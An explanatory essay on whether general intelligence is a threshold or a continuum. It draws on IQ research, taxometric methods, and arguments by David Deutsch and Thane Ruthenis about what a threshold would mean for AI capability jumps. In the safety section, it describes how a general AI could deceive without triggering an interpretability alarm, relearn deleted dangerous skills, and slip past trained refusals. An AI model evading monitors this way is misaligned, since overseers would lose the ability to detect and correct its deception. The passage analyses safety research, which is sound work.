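# Is general intelligence a threshold or a continuum, and what follows for AI capability jumps

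## What would a threshold in general intelligence be?

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and reason across many kinds of problem. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but can only do arithmetic. An ordinary person can learn arithmetic, cooking, chess and a second language, though usually not to a high level. Writers on the mind disagree about whether this capacity is a matter of degree. On the threshold view, a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, just as a number is either prime or not. On the continuum view, general intelligence varies by degree, like height, and people draw any line between "general" and "not general" for convenience.

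If general intelligence has a threshold, an AI system might stay below it for years and then improve a great deal at once. Without a threshold, there is one less reason to expect such a jump. Humans are the obvious place to look for evidence, since psychologists have tested them for more than a century. But it is hard to answer whether people divide into those who can think generally and those who cannot, or what either answer would imply for AI, partly because "general intelligence" has a technical meaning in psychology that differs from the everyday one, and partly because "threshold" can mean several things.

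### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even unrelated ones. Similarly, people who score above average on vocabulary tests tend to score above average on tests of arithmetic, memory and shape puzzles. Psychologists measure the strength of this tendency with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The positive manifold is the finding that scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively with one another. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, count it among the most replicated findings in psychology. But *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, points to an archive of hundreds of correlation tables from IQ tests, many of which contain low,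 zero or negative correlations between items.

Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a thousand adults and finds the following correlations (the numbers are invented). In the digit span test, people repeat a string of digits from memory.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | | | |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | | |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | |
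| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman proposed that a single hidden quantity, the general factor or *g*, lies behind all the correlations in a table like this. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*. If two tests have only *g* in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings, so the loadings can be calculated from the correlations. Multiplying vocabulary–arithmetic (0.56) by vocabulary–puzzles (0.48) and dividing by arithmetic–puzzles (0.42) cancels the arithmetic and puzzle loadings. This leaves the square of the vocabulary loading, 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for digit span. Using digit span instead of puzzles to find the vocabulary loading (0.56 × 0.40 ÷ 0.35) gives 0.64 again, as it should if *g* is all the tests have in common. The squared loadings show how much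 of the variation in each test goes with *g*, from 64 per cent for vocabulary down to 25 per cent for digit span.

Real tables never fit this neatly. Spearman's critics soon showed that some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than one shared factor allows, so modern software finds the best-fitting loadings and adds more factors to account for the remaining correlations. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation. On the invented table, it captures about 57 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical range of 40 to 60 per cent for real batteries of human tests, which is a lot for one number but still leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained.

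This calculation uses only differences between people. One person can rank higher on *g* than another, but it makes no sense to say that *g* makes up sixty per cent of someone's mind. If every adult got identical scores, there would be no correlations to analyse and no general factor, even if they were all highly intelligent. A strong general factor also doesn't imply high scores. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compares groups of Austrians who took the same test between 2005 and 2018, and reports that scores rose while the positive manifold weakened. Psychologists also dispute whether any single thing in the mind corresponds to the factor. Schmank and colleagues write that *g* follows mathematically from the positive manifold but is not a necessary explanation of it.

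### IQ scores and the layers beneath them

An IQ score reports where a person stands among others of the same age. The test's publisher tries the test on a large representative sample, finds the average and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), and then rescales so that the average becomes 100 and the standard deviation 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average) ÷ standard deviation

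If the average raw score is 40 and the standard deviation is 8, someone who scores 52 is one and a half standard deviations above average and has an IQ of about 122. When scores follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of people fall between 85 and 115 and about 2 per cent above 130. Total scores on the widely used Wechsler tests correlate above 0.95 with scores on *g*, so researchers often treat IQ as an estimate of *g*.

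The IQ scale has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. The step from 70 to 85 also may not represent the same difference in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Test publishers often assign scores by rank, which produces a bell curve whatever the distribution of the raw scores. A smooth curve of IQs is therefore weak evidence that intelligence itself varies smoothly.

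A single IQ score also hides a lot of structure. The standard description of that structure is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers. The general factor is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory, visual processing and processing speed are in the middle, and narrow skills such as deduction or knowledge of word meanings are at the bottom. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* counts about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *Giftedness* describes a later version with 16 broad abilities. A checklist of machine abilities based on CHC would therefore depend on which version it used.

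The three psychologists for whom the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is named disagreed about its top layer, general intelligence (*g*). McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts that a test author, Richard Woodcock, brokered the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons. John Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction that matched no real ability. John Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, though he conceded in print that it could be an artefact of the mathematics. Raymond Cattell preferred several general capacities to one. McGrew's own analysis, which he began with Carroll in 2003, covers 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. The tests' loadings on *g* ranged from 0.25 to 0.86, and 35 of the 46 were 0.50 or higher. This indicates a large general factor, but people can still be good at some things and poor at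 others. The analysis doesn't settle whether a threshold, if there is one, would concern general ability as a whole or a single ingredient such as working memory.

### Three places a sharp change can lie

A threshold in mechanism is a change in how a mind works, such as gaining a new procedure. A threshold in ability is a sharp change in how well the mind scores on tests. A threshold in consequences is a sharp change in what its work achieves, such as whether a student passes or an employer can hand over a whole job. People who argue about thresholds often switch between these meanings, which matters because one kind of threshold can occur without the others.

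Reading in a foreign language is a convenient example. In *The Percentage of Words Known in a Text and Reading Comprehension*, Schmitt, Jiang and Grabe (2011) gave 661 learners of English a checklist of words from two articles, then the articles, then questions about them. Learners who knew 90 per cent of the words answered about half the questions correctly, and those who knew all the words answered about three quarters correctly. Between those levels, the average score rose in nearly a straight line, with no sudden jump in comprehension.

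Yet language teachers had long worked with two thresholds, knowing 95 per cent or 98 per cent of the words in a text, and both came from pass marks on comprehension tests. Batia Laufer chose 95 per cent in a 1989 study because it best separated students who scored at least 55 per cent, the lowest passing grade at Haifa University, from those who scored less. Hu and Nation, in 2000, required 12 correct answers out of 14 on their multiple-choice test and arrived at 98 per cent. Their readers' average score rose from 6.1 when they knew 80 per cent of the words to 9.5 at 90 per cent, 10.2 at 95 per cent and 12.2 at 100 per cent. Over the same range, the number who understood the story "adequately" rose from none to 10 out of 17.

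The threshold depends on where the pass mark is set. On the figures of Schmitt and colleagues, a student needs to know about 95 per cent of the words in a text for a course that requires 60 per cent comprehension, and all of them for a course that requires 75 per cent. Although ability varies smoothly, each student still either gets a place on the course or does not.

Individual readers also vary widely around the average line. Webb, Pellicer-Sánchez and Wang (2025), in *Lexical Coverage and Reading Comprehension Revisited*, repeated part of Hu and Nation's experiment with 94 advanced learners and found no statistically significant difference in scores between those who knew 90, 95 and 98 per cent of the words in the story. The share of known words explained only 11 per cent of the variation in scores, so anyone who used a "98 per cent rule" to predict one reader's success would often be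 wrong.

Some researchers find a bend in the scores themselves. In *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, O'Reilly and colleagues (2019) tested 3,534 high school students on their knowledge of ecology and then on their understanding of texts about it. They used broken-line regression, which fits two straight lines to the data and searches for the best place to join them. Below the join, students who knew more understood the texts only slightly better (a standardised slope of 0.18). Above it, the relation was strong (0.81). Here knowledge can grow gradually but help comprehension mainly after a certain point, which is a threshold in ability that doesn't depend on a pass mark.

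A bend can also be real but make little difference. Ludewig, Hübner and Schroeder (2022), in *Vocabulary, text coverage, word frequency and the lexical threshold in elementary school*, ran the same kind of analysis on 924 German fourth graders and found a join at 56 per cent of words known. Each additional ten percentage points of words known went with about 0.66 of a point more on a 20-point test below the join and 0.79 above it. A curve fitted the data only slightly better than a straight line, explaining 54.4 per cent of the differences in the children's comprehension ability rather than 51.8. These bends do not contradict the straight line that Schmitt and colleagues found, because their readers all knew at least 90 per cent of the words, and a study cannot detect a bend outside the range it samples. The same caution applies to tests of intelligence.

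Mechanism and scores can also change separately. A child who grasps that letters stand for sounds has a new way of reading, perhaps within a few weeks, but may need years of practice before test results reflect it. So whether scores rise smoothly or suddenly is not enough to show whether a new mechanism has appeared.

### Between people, within a child, between species

Whether we find a threshold also depends on what we compare. Adult heights vary smoothly, with no gap between short and tall people, even though nearly all of those adults had a growth spurt as teenagers. Even careful measurements of humans can't tell us how giraffes came to be so much taller.

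Intelligence allows the same three comparisons. A threshold between people would put some adults on one side of a line and some on the other. A threshold within one growing child would appear as a change at some age, and if every child made the change by the age of six, adult scores would not show it. A threshold between species might separate all humans from all other apes, and comparing humans with each other could not reveal it. The general factor describes differences between people. In the traditional theory of *g*, as Schmank and colleagues describe it, the factor is a power inside each person, but the correlations alone do not establish that.

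### What the answer would mean for AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of mental work, though its exact definition is disputed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" as its standard and takes its list of abilities from CHC theory in psychology. Most of the AI debate, however, has not involved psychologists. As Krakauer points out, "general intelligence" in psychology describes how far abilities correlate, whereas in AI it usually refers to how many things a system can do, so a system could have it in one sense but not the other.

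A capability jump is a gain in AI ability well above the earlier trend. If the best score on a test had been rising five points a year and a new system raised it by twenty, that would be a jump of four years' progress.

If people divided into generalists and non-generalists, a fairly small difference between brains would be enough to make someone a generalist, because human brains are built to much the same plan. It would then be reasonable to worry that a modest improvement could do the same for a machine. AGI would also have a natural definition, because there would be a real threshold to define it by. If people do not divide this way, defenders of the threshold view have to place the threshold elsewhere, at a point in childhood or between humans and other apes, and find evidence for it there. Even that evidence would not settle whether AI capabilities will jump. A new mechanism might improve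 an AI system's scores only gradually, and a system whose scores rise by a point or two could still take over a job in the month it becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised.

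## Why do some people think general intelligence is all-or-nothing?

Most of the case for the threshold view comes from the theory of computation, where some properties are all-or-nothing. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded quantum computing, and Thane Ruthenis, in the LessWrong essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), both start from that theory. Deutsch thinks an AGI would be a person, about as dangerous as other people, while Ruthenis thinks it will kill everyone unless its makers can set its goals precisely. But both believe that nothing lies halfway between a general mind and a non-general one.

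### Turing-completeness

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an endless tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol and follows a finite table of rules to write a symbol, change its internal state and move one place left or right. Machines this simple can carry out any procedure a modern computer can, given enough time. Turing also found that one machine can imitate any other if the other's rule table is written on its tape. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate any Turing machine.

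Systems without this property have limits that incremental improvements can't remove. For example, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape can't always check whether every opening bracket in a formula has a closing partner. It loses count once the brackets nest deeply enough, and adding states only raises the depth at which it fails. With a tape to write on, the machine can handle any depth, and with the right table of rules it can also run any other program.

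### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch calls this sort of change a jump to universality. One example in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) is how people write numbers. A system that needs a new symbol for each larger unit eventually runs out of symbols, but with ten digits and a rule about position, people can write any whole number. He thinks people made a similar jump when they became universal explainers, able in principle to explain anything that has an explanation. He expects AI to arrive by the same kind of jump, from "something much less powerful". Imitating a person comes in degrees, so on this view a chatbot that gets better at imitation is no closer to thinking. Deutsch offers this partly as a guess. He allows that intermediate levels of universality could exist, but knows of no plausible argument for them.

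In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form, he added that we might need only one more idea to reach AGI, since humans and chimpanzees have so few differences in their DNA.

Deutsch's argument is partly about hardware. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can reproduce the computations of any other. Deutsch concludes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. He told Naval Ravikant and Brett Hall in *The Deutsch Files II* (2024) that aliens from Alpha Centauri might have computers with more speed and memory, but they couldn't compute anything ours can't. He also argues that specialised brain parts make no difference. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined someone born without the part of the brain that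 produces love. That part works by passing electrical and chemical signals, so a device that computed the same signals could do its job.

Yet a universal computer is not a universal explainer. A laptop is as universal a computer as a brain, and a person could work through a program by hand with no idea what it was for. For Deutsch, being a universal explainer is a property of the program a brain runs, so he needs another argument for it, which he gives in reply to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if we lack speed or memory, computers will supply it, as pencil and paper already do. If we lack something else, then part of the world is inexplicable, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

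But something could have an explanation that human minds can't reach. When Patel asked what could falsify the belief that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said that no experiment could, because it was a philosophical theory. He argued that anyone who proposes a limit must explain why it holds, as mathematicians do when they prove a question undecidable. That is a fair demand to make of someone who claims to know of a particular limit, but failure to meet it is weak evidence that there are no limits, since a mind with a blind spot would struggle to describe it.

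A jump to universality may also have no visible effects for a long time. Deutsch argues that our ancestors were already thinking before anatomically modern humans appeared, because nobody can learn to make clothes and campfires from their elders without understanding what each action is for. Yet little changed for hundreds of thousands of years afterward, which he blames on cultures that suppressed any departure from tradition. If he is right, our ancestors crossed a threshold in how their minds worked, and it had hardly any consequences for thousands of generations.

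Deutsch also doesn't think developers can test for AGI as they test other software, because a general mind has no fixed task and chooses its own problems. The Decoder, in *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, reports that he does accept one test, proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it, Deutsch would find that convincing.

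### Ruthenis's planner

Ruthenis uses Turing-completeness to show that a capability can be binary, and probability theory to show that there may be only one right way to have it. Someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 50 per cent chance of no rain would pay £70 for a ticket worth £100 if it rains and £50 for a ticket worth £100 if it doesn't, and would lose £20 whatever the weather. Only the ordinary laws of probability meet a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning. Perhaps general intelligence is similar, and every general mind has to work in the same way.

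Humans, for example, can form a concept of almost anything and then treat it as a single item. They can think of a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. This saves working memory, and they can combine the new concepts into larger ones.

In the comments under the essay, Ruthenis argued that a mind needs both a Turing-complete way of building concepts and a planning algorithm that can put any new concept to use. General intelligence, on this account, is the planning algorithm. Without it, a mind can't benefit from a new concept until trial and error has shown what to do with it. Suppose you forget everything about noughts and crosses, hear the rules again, and have an hour to think before you play a machine that moves at random. You would probably work out from the rules that the centre square is valuable, and win easily without a practice game. An animal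 that finds a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it, and learns what it is and whether it is good to eat at the same moment.

Ruthenis believed in 2023 that language models had no such planner. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 could correctly add 3 to it, though it had almost certainly never seen the word before. Ruthenis thought the model had a ready-made routine for variables and slotted the new word into it. A system with enough routines, at enough levels of abstraction, could look general and still be unable to make new routines of its own. Ruthenis gave a less than 2 per cent chance that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already a weak general intelligence, but admitted that outward behaviour could hardly settle the question.

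A mind that has the planner may not use it well at first. The planner might have little computing power, run only now and then, or give way to older habits, and the mind might be unskilled at directing it. People differ in all these respects, and our species hunted and gathered for thousands of years with modern-sized brains before it built civilisations. So Ruthenis expects the mechanism to change before ability does. In AI, the whole transition might take only a few steps of a single training run, because developers already give their systems far more computing power and knowledge than a minimal general mind would need.

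### Why the line would matter for safety

AI safety researchers learn a lot by finding a fault in a model, trying a remedy and testing whether it worked. If general intelligence is binary, all of that experience so far may come from systems that lack it. Ruthenis describes several ways this experience could mislead researchers. Suppose they find the part of a model that handles deception and build an alarm that goes off whenever that part is active. A general mind could devise a new way to deceive that does not use that part, so the alarm would not go off. If they delete a dangerous skill, a general mind could work it out again. If they train a model to reject plans that hurt people, its trained reactions may not cover a kind of harm that never came up in training.

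Testing a weak general system might not help much, because the older routines would still produce nearly all of its behaviour. Even a safety method that ignored the planner would appear to work in those tests.

One commenter asked Ruthenis whether any humans have the property and, if they do but still can't take over the world, why an AI that acquires it would be so much more dangerous. The commenter suggested that developers could add computing power slowly and study the system while it was no smarter than a person. Ruthenis replied that nearly all humans have the property, but that nothing in AI training would make it stop at their level. Ruthenis added that developers would not know when to stop without tools that can detect the planner directly, because a general system of ordinary human ability behaves much like a very good system of the older kind.

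This reply preserves the safety argument but makes the threshold view harder to check, because it is hard to collect evidence for a difference that nobody can see from outside. The commenter suggested removing every trace of some scientific field from a system's training data, giving it the problems that first led people to create the field, and seeing whether it can invent the field again. Ruthenis agreed that this test would be useful. Choosing the field is difficult, because a system might fill a small gap by combining things it already knows, while most humans would also fail if the gap were too large.

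### A very low bar

Turing-completeness is easy to achieve, and ordinary computers achieved it decades ago. Even very simple systems can have it. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight rules cover every case, and with a suitable background pattern the row is Turing-complete.

Language models are also capable of universal computation. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini found a universal machine with 2,027 rules and wrote a single prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every one correctly. The model used its own output as memory, which the researchers fed back to it piece by piece. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that even an untrained language model with random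 settings is capable of universal computation. Left to itself, such a model writes gibberish, so something other than universal computation must make a mind capable.

All this is compatible with Ruthenis's view, in which the planner is a further ingredient. But general-purpose planners are not new either. In a critical comment on the essay, cfoster0 pointed to the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s, and to AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings before it acts. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, but researchers have built cut-down versions. According to cfoster0, these have brought much smaller gains than other improvements have.

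Ruthenis answered that a general planner is useful only to a mind that already has a complicated picture of the world and many rules of thumb. Otherwise, the programmers who tried to hand-code intelligence last century would have succeeded. cfoster0 took this to suggest that most of the capability comes from the knowledge, which accumulates gradually. Ruthenis countered that general intelligence is what produces such knowledge.

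The remaining claim is that adding the right planner to a system that already knows a great deal will make it far more capable. This is narrower than what the analogy with computers seemed to support. It may be true, but it is a guess about how minds work, and Turing's mathematics gives no particular reason to believe it.

### Finite minds

One objection is that nothing in the physical world ever jumps to universality, because Turing's machine has an endless tape and no brain or computer does. Strictly speaking, a computer with a fixed memory is in the same position as the bracket checker, since some programs will always be too big for it. Deutsch replies that a computer's memory can grow as needed, and that what a machine can compute is separate from how much time and memory it has. He told Patel that nobody can understand computational universality without making this distinction.

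This is a good answer for computers, since memory is cheap, but it is less convincing for minds. Suppose someone carries out one step of a program per second by hand, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years. They will complete 288 million steps, which a laptop can do in under a second. In Deutsch's terms the two differ only in speed, but the laptop can finish jobs that the person would not live to finish. Understanding may be harder still to extend, because someone who works through a long proof on paper may never hold enough of it in mind at once to see why it works.

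Deutsch would overcome the brain's limits on speed and memory by adding hardware to it. Perhaps that would work, but until someone does it, people have the speed and memory they were born with. Both come in degrees, so even if all people are universal in Deutsch's sense, what they can do in practice may still vary smoothly.

### Animals and people who seem to have some of it

If generality is all-or-nothing, no creature should have only a little of it. Patel described a cat that wants to get through a closed door and jumps from a countertop onto the handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. To Patel, this looked like forming and testing a theory, and therefore like a limited kind of creativity.

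Deutsch disagreed. He argued that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest can cope with an arrangement of trees it has never seen because its genes contain a sophisticated program for turning whatever it sees into suitable behaviour. Another wolf in its place would do the same. A dog stuck in a bush, he said, just shakes itself because it has no idea of making matters temporarily worse to get out. He added that no animal can tell a story, which takes much less programming than catching a rabbit but does take creativity. Patel still found it hard to imagine how a cat's ancestors could have acquired genetic knowledge that fits door handles. Deutsch thought that a program for jumping on branches would be enough. The weakness of this reply is that "a sophisticated inherited program" could explain almost anything clever an animal does.

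Ruthenis offers some evidence for a line between humans and other animals. Researchers seem able to work out what any animal is doing and why. If people merely had a larger set of special skills, other species should have skills that baffle us. Octopuses, for example, would regularly get what they wanted by means no human could follow. The commenter cfoster0 says our understanding of animals came slowly, as language let people pool what they had learned over many generations. Another commenter doubts we would know if there were something we could not grasp.

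Ruthenis also granted that other animals might have the planner but less for it to work with. If they do, the planner can't be what separates people from them, and language and culture become the likelier explanation. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Ruthenis maintained that language and culture are impossible without the planner, which is hard to reconcile with the concession.

People also differ widely in how easily they handle abstract ideas. Deutsch attributes these differences, including some adults' failure at simple reading tasks, mostly to what people have learned and wanted to learn. Ruthenis thinks everyone has the same planner, but some people's planners have more working memory and computing power. Either could be right, and on both accounts comparing adults' test scores would not reveal a threshold. One commenter on the essay who tried to think of general intelligence as binary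 reported swinging between doubting that humans have it and believing that most animals and language models do.

### A sharp line with smooth quantities beneath it

The commenter who had asked about humans believed that universality is binary but still expected no jump in capability. On this view, underlying quantities, such as the complexity and generality of a system's learned rules of thumb, rise fairly smoothly, and the system becomes universal when they pass a certain value. Nothing dramatic need happen at that point, and the language models of 2023 might already have passed it.

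Ruthenis replied that a universal system can sustain its own progress because it can build new ideas from its earlier ones without waiting for an experiment or a training signal. The commenter agreed that this would be a new feedback loop, but said that others already exist, such as AI that helps researchers build better AI, and did not see why the new one should be much stronger. Ruthenis answered that thinking is faster than experimenting. AI systems have learned to predict protein folding better than any method scientists devised by hand, which suggests that existing data in other fields may also hold discoveries people have missed.

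Another commenter suggested an analogy from arithmetic. Suppose that each idea leads on average to *r* further ideas, each of those leads to *r* more, and so on. Starting with *a* ideas, the total is

S = a + ar + ar² + ar³ + …

Everything after the first term is *r* times the whole sum, so S = a + rS. If *r* is below 1, this gives S = a/(1 − r).

| r | Total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2a |
| 0.75 | 4a |
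| 0.9 | 10a |
| 1 | no limit |

The total is finite for every value of *r* below 1 and unlimited at 1, so a real either-or property can depend on a quantity that changes smoothly. Finding only gradual change in the ingredients of intelligence therefore doesn't refute the threshold view. But the last row looks like a leap partly because the table skips everything between 0.9 and 1. The total is 20a at *r* = 0.95, 100a at 0.99 and 1,000a at 0.999, so anyone who watched it as *r* rose slowly would have plenty of warning.

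Reaching an unlimited total also takes unlimited time. The next table shows the total after a given number of rounds, just below, at and just above the threshold.

| Rounds | r = 0.99 | r = 1 | r = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6a | 10a | 10.5a |
| 100 | 63a | 100a | 170a |
| 1,000 | 100a | 1,000a | 2.1 million a |

The three would be hard to tell apart after ten rounds, but would have almost nothing in common after a thousand. This is how a mind could grow into its generality, as Ruthenis supposes, but it is not evidence that any mind does. Nobody has measured *r* for a person or a machine, and if good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, *r* will fall and the growth may stop. The length of a round also matters. A thousand rounds would take about 25,000 years if each takes a human generation, but about six weeks if an AI system needs an hour for each.

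## Do people's test scores fall into separate groups?

Graphs of people's IQ scores have a single smooth peak, not the two peaks one might expect if some adults could think generally and others could not. The single peak proves little, though, because test publishers often create it by assigning scores by rank.

Researchers sometimes convert scores to fit a bell curve too. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The raw scores on more than half of their 12 tests did not follow a bell curve, so they converted the children's ranks into scores that did. With 1,000 children, the 300th from the bottom gets the equivalent of an IQ of 92, no matter how many raw marks separate that child from the 301st. Arden and Plomin were studying correlations and assumed that true abilities follow a bell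 curve, so the converted scores can't be evidence that abilities do.

### Two groups under one peak

Even if the scores came straight from nature, one peak would not rule out two groups. Suppose that half of all adults are "generalists" with an average score of 109, the other half are "non-generalists" with an average of 91, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12. The overall average is 100. The variance (the standard deviation squared) is the variance within the groups plus the squared distance from each group's average to the overall average:

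12² + 9² = 144 + 81 = 225 = 15²

The whole population has an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as on a real IQ test. About 67 per cent of people score between 85 and 115, and 2.0 per cent score above 130. In a true bell curve, those figures are 68 per cent and 2.3 per cent. The graph of scores has one peak, and few people would guess from it that the population contains two kinds of mind.

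Two equal-sized groups with the same spread produce a bimodal distribution, meaning one with two peaks, only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, which here means more than 24 points. A bell curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its average and upward beyond that. The combined curve therefore dips midway between the averages only if that point is more than one standard deviation from each, and otherwise it peaks there. When one group is much smaller than the other, the gap has to be larger still, and the small group may only thicken one end of the graph.

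Two peaks in the scores also don't prove that there are two groups, because a test can produce them even if ability varies smoothly. If every question has about the same difficulty, people slightly below that level will fail most of them and people slightly above it will pass most.

### Looking for groups with three tests

The American psychologist Paul Meehl wanted to know whether people prone to schizophrenia form a separate group. From the 1960s, he and his colleagues developed taxometric analysis, a family of statistical tests of whether people fall into separate groups or differ only by degree. They published it in a series of technical reports, according to Ruscio and Wang (2021). The tests use the relations between several sets of scores, rather than the shape of one set.

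The best-known procedure is MAXCOV (maximum covariance). Covariance is a correlation before rescaling. To calculate it for two tests, a researcher multiplies each person's distances from the two averages, then averages the products over everyone. MAXCOV needs three measures. The researcher sorts people by the first, cuts them into slices from lowest to highest, and calculates the covariance of the other two within each slice.

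Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, illustrates this with height, voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues in a sample of men and women. The shortest tenth of the sample are nearly all women and the tallest tenth nearly all men, and within each sex pitch and sensitivity are unrelated. People of middling height are a mixture of the two. Because women on average have higher voices and pick up more nonverbal cues, pitch and sensitivity rise together in this mixture, and their covariance peaks there. From that peak, a researcher could infer that the sample contained two groups without knowing anyone's sex.

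The size of the peak follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of a slice that belongs to the higher-scoring group, and let the groups' averages differ by D₁ on the second test and D₂ on the third. On the second test, the higher group's average is then (1 − p)D₁ above the average for the slice, and the lower group's is pD₁ below it. The third test works the same way. If the tests are unrelated within each group, only the difference between the groups contributes:

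covariance = p × (1 − p)D₁ × (1 − p)D₂ + (1 − p) × pD₁ × pD₂ = p(1 − p)D₁D₂

The value of p(1 − p) is 0 in a slice with only one group and is highest, at 0.25, in an evenly mixed slice.

The imaginary generalists and non-generalists now take three tests, averaging 109 and 91 on each. D₁ and D₂ are both 18, so D₁D₂ is 324. The last column of the table shows a different population with no groups, in which a single, smoothly varying general factor has a loading of 0.6 on every test.

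| Score on first test | Share of generalists | Covariance with two groups | Covariance with no groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2% | 7 | 52 |
| 80 | 8% | 23 | 52 |
| 90 | 22% | 56 | 52 |
| 100 | 50% | 81 | 52 |
| 110 | 78% | 56 | 52 |
| 120 | 92% | 23 | 52 |
| 130 | 98% | 7 | 52 |

Both populations have the same averages and standard deviations, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.36 in both. Spearman's method for finding *g* would give a loading of 0.6 in either case. A positive manifold can therefore come from either two kinds of people or smooth variation, and distinguishing them requires a method like MAXCOV.

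### Why early results were unreliable

The peak can be harder to see in real data. Mental tests would surely correlate within each group too, which raises the whole curve and makes the peak less prominent. If one group is much smaller than the other, the peak also shifts toward one end. Ruscio points out that in a sample with 10 per cent men, the slice with the most even mixture of men and women may be the tallest or second tallest tenth, so the curve may climb all the way to its right-hand end.

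Skewed scores can also produce the same climb without any groups. If most people score near the bottom of every test, those in the lower slices hardly differ from one another, so their covariance is small. Scores spread out in the higher slices, so the covariance grows. For decades researchers judged by eye whether a curve had a peak, and a rising curve could come from either a small group or skewed scores.

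In 2007 Ruscio and two colleagues introduced a better method. The researcher generates two artificial datasets with the same sample size, distributions and correlations as the real one, one containing two groups and the other only differences of degree. The same procedure then produces a curve for each of the three datasets, and the researcher calculates which artificial curve the real one resembles more. The resulting index runs from 0 (differences of degree) to 1 (groups). Ruscio recommends averaging it over three procedures and treating values between 0.45 and 0.55 as ambiguous. In 100,000 simulated samples where the right answer was known, about 5 per cent were ambiguous by this rule, and 99.4 per cent of the rest were classified correctly.

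The new method overturned many earlier results. Nick Haslam and two colleagues reviewed 311 taxometric findings in 2012. The original researchers had reported groups in 38.9 per cent of them, but after allowing for weak methods the reviewers estimated the true rate at 14.0 per cent. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) brought the total to 502 findings and compared those that used the index with those that did not. The table shows how many in each set favoured separate groups.

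| | Without the index | With the index |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 107 of 185 (58%) | 53 of 317 (17%) |
| Schizotypy (traits linked to schizophrenia) | 29 of 33 | 1 of 11 |
| Normal personality | 7 of 28 | 0 of 52 |

The evidence for Meehl's own proposed group thus mostly disappeared. Haslam and colleagues found that larger samples gave, if anything, slightly more support to differences of degree, which suggests that the newer studies aren't simply missing small groups. The method can also detect real groups. They judged seven variables plausibly categorical, including biological sex, autism and problem gambling.

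None of this is evidence about intelligence. Intelligence is not among the review's 17 subject areas, and the only IQ study it includes is of young children with autism. Personality could vary smoothly even if general reasoning did not, so the review offers only a lesson about method, which is that a claim to have found separate groups needs comparison data to support it.

### The evidence on intelligence itself

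There are very few taxometric studies of intelligence. One is *Intellectual giftedness in adult lifespan* (Toffalini, Borella and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether people with IQs of 125 or more form a separate group. It used the sample on which the Italian version of the Wechsler adult test was standardised, 2,173 Italians aged 16 to 90, of whom 111 scored that high. Because everyone came from one representative sample, the study avoided the common mistake of recruiting gifted and ordinary people separately and then finding two groups because of how they were recruited.

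The index averaged 0.438 with ten subtests and 0.452 with 15. Toffalini and colleagues concluded that giftedness is the upper end of a continuum because both values are below 0.5. Under the rule Ruscio recommends, however, 0.452 is just inside the ambiguous range. Ruscio also describes a more cautious rule that treats everything from 0.40 to 0.60 as ambiguous, which would include both results. For comparison, the 52 findings on normal personality averaged 0.338.

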